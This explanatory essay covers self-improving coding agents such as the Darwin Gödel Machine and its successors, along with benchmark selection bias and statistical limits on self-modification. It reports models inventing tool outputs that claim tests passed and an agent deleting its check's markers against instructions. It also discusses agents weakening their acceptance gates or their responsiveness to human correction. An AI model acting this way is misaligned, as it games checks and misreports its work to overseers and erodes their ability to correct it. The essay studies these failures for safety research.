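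The improvements often helped other language models too. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of 200 problems, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent with the same model. With two models other than the one used in its tests, the best Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points, or about three problems out of 225 each. Differences this small could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements are general.

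People still chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for the archive and for picking parents, and the agents could not change any of these. People also supplied the language model, which the agents never retrained. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining to future work because of the computation it would need.

### Better parents and better evidence

Several groups have since tried to make the search more efficient. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which a team at the Saudi university KAUST introduced in 2025, picks parents by the combined results of each agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 problems and its descendants solved 12 of 40, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 28 of 40. A has the better score of its own, but the combined total is 32 of 50 for B and only 18 of 50 for A, so the system will usually pick B. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which still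 gives A a chance.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem behind this rule. Under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true long-run productivity of each agent's family could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate this productivity from a limited number of tests, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this selection rule but changes the evidence an agent sees before it rewrites itself. In earlier systems, the agent saw its record on one failed problem and could mistake an accident for a general weakness. The new system sometimes shows the agent two of its own records so it can look for a fault common to both. At other times, it shows the agent how one from another family handled the same problem. These records already exist, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

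Liu and colleagues gave both systems the same starting agent, the same language model and the same budget of 200 test attempts and 24 rewrites. They also tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot, without further changes, on two benchmarks that had not been used to evolve them.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley–Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
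| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (new to the agents) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (new to the agents) | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The first two rows use samples of about 60 problems, so the two systems differ by only three problems on SWE-bench Verified. The gap on Polyglot is more convincing, although Liu and colleagues say the cost of the experiments limited how many independent runs they could report. When they removed the comparison between families, their system's Polyglot score fell to 74.6 percent. That is below the Huxley–Gödel Machine's 77.9 percent, even though the reduced system still used one kind of evidence that the Huxley–Gödel Machine doesn't, which suggests that luck can move these scores by several points.

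The third row shows that the Huxley–Gödel agent, which had gained 27 points on Polyglot, did slightly worse than the starting agent on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the large Polyglot gain carried over.

Language models also improved between the two papers. The 2026 experiments started with an agent that solved 68.3 percent of its SWE-bench Verified sample before any rewriting, while the best agent in the 2025 experiments solved 50 percent of a larger sample. The starting agents and samples differed, but most of the gap probably comes from a better language model, which neither system had trained.

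Other work changes what an agent can rewrite, or when. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that getting better at a task also makes an agent better at rewriting itself. This is plausible when the task is programming, since rewriting oneself is also programming, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry may be no better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* therefore combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program that can rewrite both.

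### The best of many noisy scores

All these systems use a score in place of something they cannot observe. The test problems are a small sample of those the agent might meet, so the score is an imperfect guide to the environment. Passing the tests is also a proxy for the utility that matters, which is the value of good software to its users. A larger sample would make the score a better guide to the environment, but not necessarily to that utility.

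Sampling error does more harm when a system picks the highest of many scores. Suppose two agents each have a 50 percent chance of solving any problem, and each attempts two problems. The better of their two scores is 2 if at least one agent solves both problems, which has probability 7/16. It is 0 if neither agent solves any, which has probability 1/16, and it is 1 the remaining 8/16 of the time. The better score therefore averages 22/16, or about 69 percent of the two problems, although each agent's true success rate is 50 percent.

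The effect grows with the number of agents. If 80 agents each have a 20 percent chance of solving any problem, and each attempts 50 problems, the best score will average about 35 percent. Someone who compared it with the true starting rate would report a gain of 15 points, even though no agent had improved. Each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, but choosing an agent for its high score introduces bias because high scores are partly due to luck.

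An agent that maximised expected utility with sensible starting probabilities would allow for this. Suppose one rewrite in ten raises the chance of solving a problem from 20 to 30 percent, and the rest have no effect. A new agent solves 15 of 50 problems, or 30 percent. That result is about four times as likely if the rewrite worked than if it didn't, so the odds that it worked rise from 1:9 to about 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. The best estimate of the agent's success rate is then 0.31 × 30 + 0.69 × 20, or about 23 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine ranks its agents without making this adjustment.

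Luck cannot explain most of the agent's gain on SWE-bench. A score of 50 percent on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the agent also did well with other language models. On Polyglot, where selection used a smaller sample, the best agent's score fell from 38.0 percent on the sample to 30.7 percent on the full set of 225 problems. The starting agent scored about 14 percent on both, so the gain was 24 points on the sample but 16.5 on the full set. Selecting agents for lucky scores probably explains at least some of the difference. The agent may also have become better suited to the problems in the sample than to the others.

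The simplest remedy is to choose the agent on one set of problems and report its score on another. The second score can still be wrong, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. If the system then uses that score to choose between agents, it needs a third set of problems for the reported score.

### When a higher score is not an improvement

A benchmark can also have faulty tests. Suppose that the tests for 20 of 100 problems accept a solution only if it gives a function a particular name, which the problem description doesn't mention. Agent A writes correct software for 70 percent of problems but never guesses the name, so it passes 56 of the 100. Agent B writes correct software for 60 percent of problems, but its instructions tell it to recall the project's published solution, which gives it the names, so it passes 60. The system will prefer B, and testing both agents on a thousand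 more problems of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

An agent can recall a published solution if it was in the language model's training data. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench probably appears in the training data of many models, and chose Polyglot partly because it is less widely used. Liu and colleagues warn that scores on public benchmarks may be a poor guide to competence in real projects.

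The Darwin Gödel Machine had another possible leak. The language model that proposed improvements could see the private tests for the problem the agent had failed, so it could in principle have passed on the answers as an "improvement". Zhang and colleagues read the agents' changes and found no sign of this.

Zhang and colleagues did find a clear case of an agent raising its score without fixing the problem. In long sessions, the language model in their agents sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result, such as a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers had the system try to fix this. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points.

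One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through honest changes. Agents in its line had tried methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's output. Another agent got the full 2 after only two rewrites by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Without the markers, the check could not detect invented results, however many the model produced.

The agents cheated in this way even though they could not see the checking code, because the check relied on markers that their own code produced. This kind of cheating was more common when they could see the checking code. The agents need not have intended to cheat. A system that tries many changes and keeps the highest-scoring ones will eventually find a way to cheat if cheating is easier than solving the problem.

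### How much a learner can change and still learn

Better tests would reduce these problems, but an agent that keeps changing itself may still come to need more evidence than it has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study when this happens in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They consider a learner that starts with a family of possible models, picks the one that best fits its examples, and can also change the family.

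The main example is a learner that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as plus or minus, using the sign of a polynomial (a sum of powers of x, such as 2x² − x + 0.5). The polynomial's degree is its highest power. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can label any two points in all four possible ways, but it cannot label three points, in order, plus, minus, plus. A polynomial of degree 2 can do that, but it cannot label four points plus, minus, plus, minus.

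The capacity of a family is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Statisticians call this its VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For polynomials of degree up to d, it is d + 1.

High capacity makes a good fit less informative. If coin tosses decide the labels of ten points, some polynomial of degree 9 or less will still fit all ten, but it will be right only about half the time on new points. If a polynomial of degree 1 fitted all ten, that would be much better evidence of a real pattern, because polynomials of degree 1 can fit only 20 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

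Suppose the learner now raises the degree by one whenever doing so improves its fit. If the labels are partly random and new examples keep arriving, there will always be more noise to fit, so the degree can rise without limit while each increase looks like progress. The learner can also change how it searches for the best polynomial, which affects how quickly it finds a good fit but leaves its capacity unchanged.

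Wang and colleagues prove that such a learner keeps a standard guarantee when it modifies itself if and only if the union of all the model families its self-modification rule could lead to has finite capacity. The guarantee is that, for any chosen accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best model in the family, whatever process produces the examples.

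Limiting the capacity of each family separately is not enough. Suppose every rewrite leaves the learner with a family of exactly one polynomial. Each family has a capacity of 0, since it cannot label even one point in two ways. But if the rewrites can lead to any polynomial, the union of the families contains every polynomial and has infinite capacity.

The proof is short because it applies a classical theorem about fixed families to the union. Wang and colleagues contribute the idea of measuring the union. The result also assumes that the computer stays the same. They show that a learner can lose the guarantee by moving to a machine with too little memory, even when the capacity is 1. For example, it might need to learn the whole number at which labels switch from minus to plus, and a machine with a fixed number of memory states cannot store every possible whole number.

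For a real coding agent, how large its capacity is compared with the evidence matters more in practice than whether that capacity is finite. If the agent's code can take up at most a million bits, there are only about 2 to the power of a million possible versions, so its capacity is at most about a million. The agent meets the theorem's condition, but the guarantee would require far more examples than any benchmark contains.

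A learner with high capacity will not necessarily fail. The guarantee has to hold for every possible source of examples, including the least helpful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than such worst-case theory predicts, but they claim that a learner that keeps increasing its capacity has no general guarantee of doing so.

### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for accepting changes. The learner must test each change on validation examples, which it did not use for training, and accept the change only if it passes two gates:

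- **Validation gate:** the measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity gate:** the new family lies inside a larger family that the designers fixed beforehand, whose capacity is at most K.

Here ε is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, for every model in the larger family at once, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 7 points, say from 40 to 33 percent. In the worst case, the old model's true error was 37 percent and the new one's is 36, which is still a real improvement of 1 point.

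This solves the problem of lucky scores, no matter how many changes the learner tries before one passes, because ε covers every model in the larger family. The rule also limits how many changes the learner can accept. If the true error starts at 40 percent and the best model in the larger family has an error of 10 percent, the learner can accept at most 30 changes that each lower the error by 1 point.

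The price is a large number of examples. With n validation examples and a permitted failure probability of δ, ε is roughly proportional to

√((K + log(1/δ))/n).

Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1, K is 10 and δ is 0.05. Reducing ε to 3 points would then take about 14,400 examples. With the 60 problems that many of these experiments used, ε would be about 47 points, and a change could pass the first gate only if it lowered the error by more than 93 points. The true constant may be different, and real agents may be less prone to error than this worst case. But the calculation suggests that current benchmarks are much too small for the rule to certify the step-by-step gains that these coding agents make.

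The rule would also have rejected the changes that lowered scores but led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. A designer could avoid this by letting the system experiment freely in its archive and applying the gates only to agents that people will use. Those agents would still have to come from the family that the designer fixed in advance.

Several other assumptions are demanding. The examples must be independent draws from a source that does not change, but a coding agent's users may bring it new kinds of work as it improves. The designers must fix the larger family, the cap and the margins before looking at the validation examples. They must also calculate an upper limit on capacity. Wang and colleagues leave open how to do this for an agent that changes its tools, memory and routine all at once. They support the rule with proofs but report no experiment on a working agent.

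The gates must also be protected from the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that aims to accept more changes has a reason to weaken the gate that blocks them. The designers could make the gate impossible to modify, or require every change to it to preserve the cap, but then something has to enforce that requirement too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress. The agent that deleted the markers did something similar when it changed a part of its own code that the check depended on.

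### Staying open to correction

Passing both gates does not guarantee that people will be able to correct the agent later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that a self-modifying agent should remain "teachable", meaning that corrections can still change how it behaves in general. An agent might stop being teachable and still pass every current test of its behaviour.

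An agent with too much capacity can fail to generalize from corrections. If people give it ten corrections and its family of models is large enough, it can treat them as ten exceptions and behave as before in every other case, just as a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through ten new points and barely change elsewhere. Capping capacity does not prevent the opposite problem, too little capacity. An agent that has simplified its model of the world to improve its score may have removed a distinction that people need to explain what it did wrong.

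The agent could also change how strongly it responds to correction. If a learner adjusts itself in response to both task rewards and human corrections, and each rewrite halves the weight on corrections, then after ten rewrites a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect. The agent may still be improving at its task, so people couldn't detect this change from its benchmark score.

Wang and colleagues suspect that agents will often have a reason to make such changes, because corrections can interfere with reward. Their paper supports this hypothesis with theoretical argument and a small synthetic study, but not with evidence from deployed systems. Whether an agent has such a reason depends on how it values its future. A realistic agent with an uninfluenceable learning process, like those in the last section, would have no reason to stop learning.

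One of their proposals is to test how sensitive an agent is to a batch of corrections. Designers could run this test after each rewrite and reject the new version if it responded too weakly. But the test score would be another proxy, and selecting for it might produce agents that respond well to the test corrections and ignore the rest.
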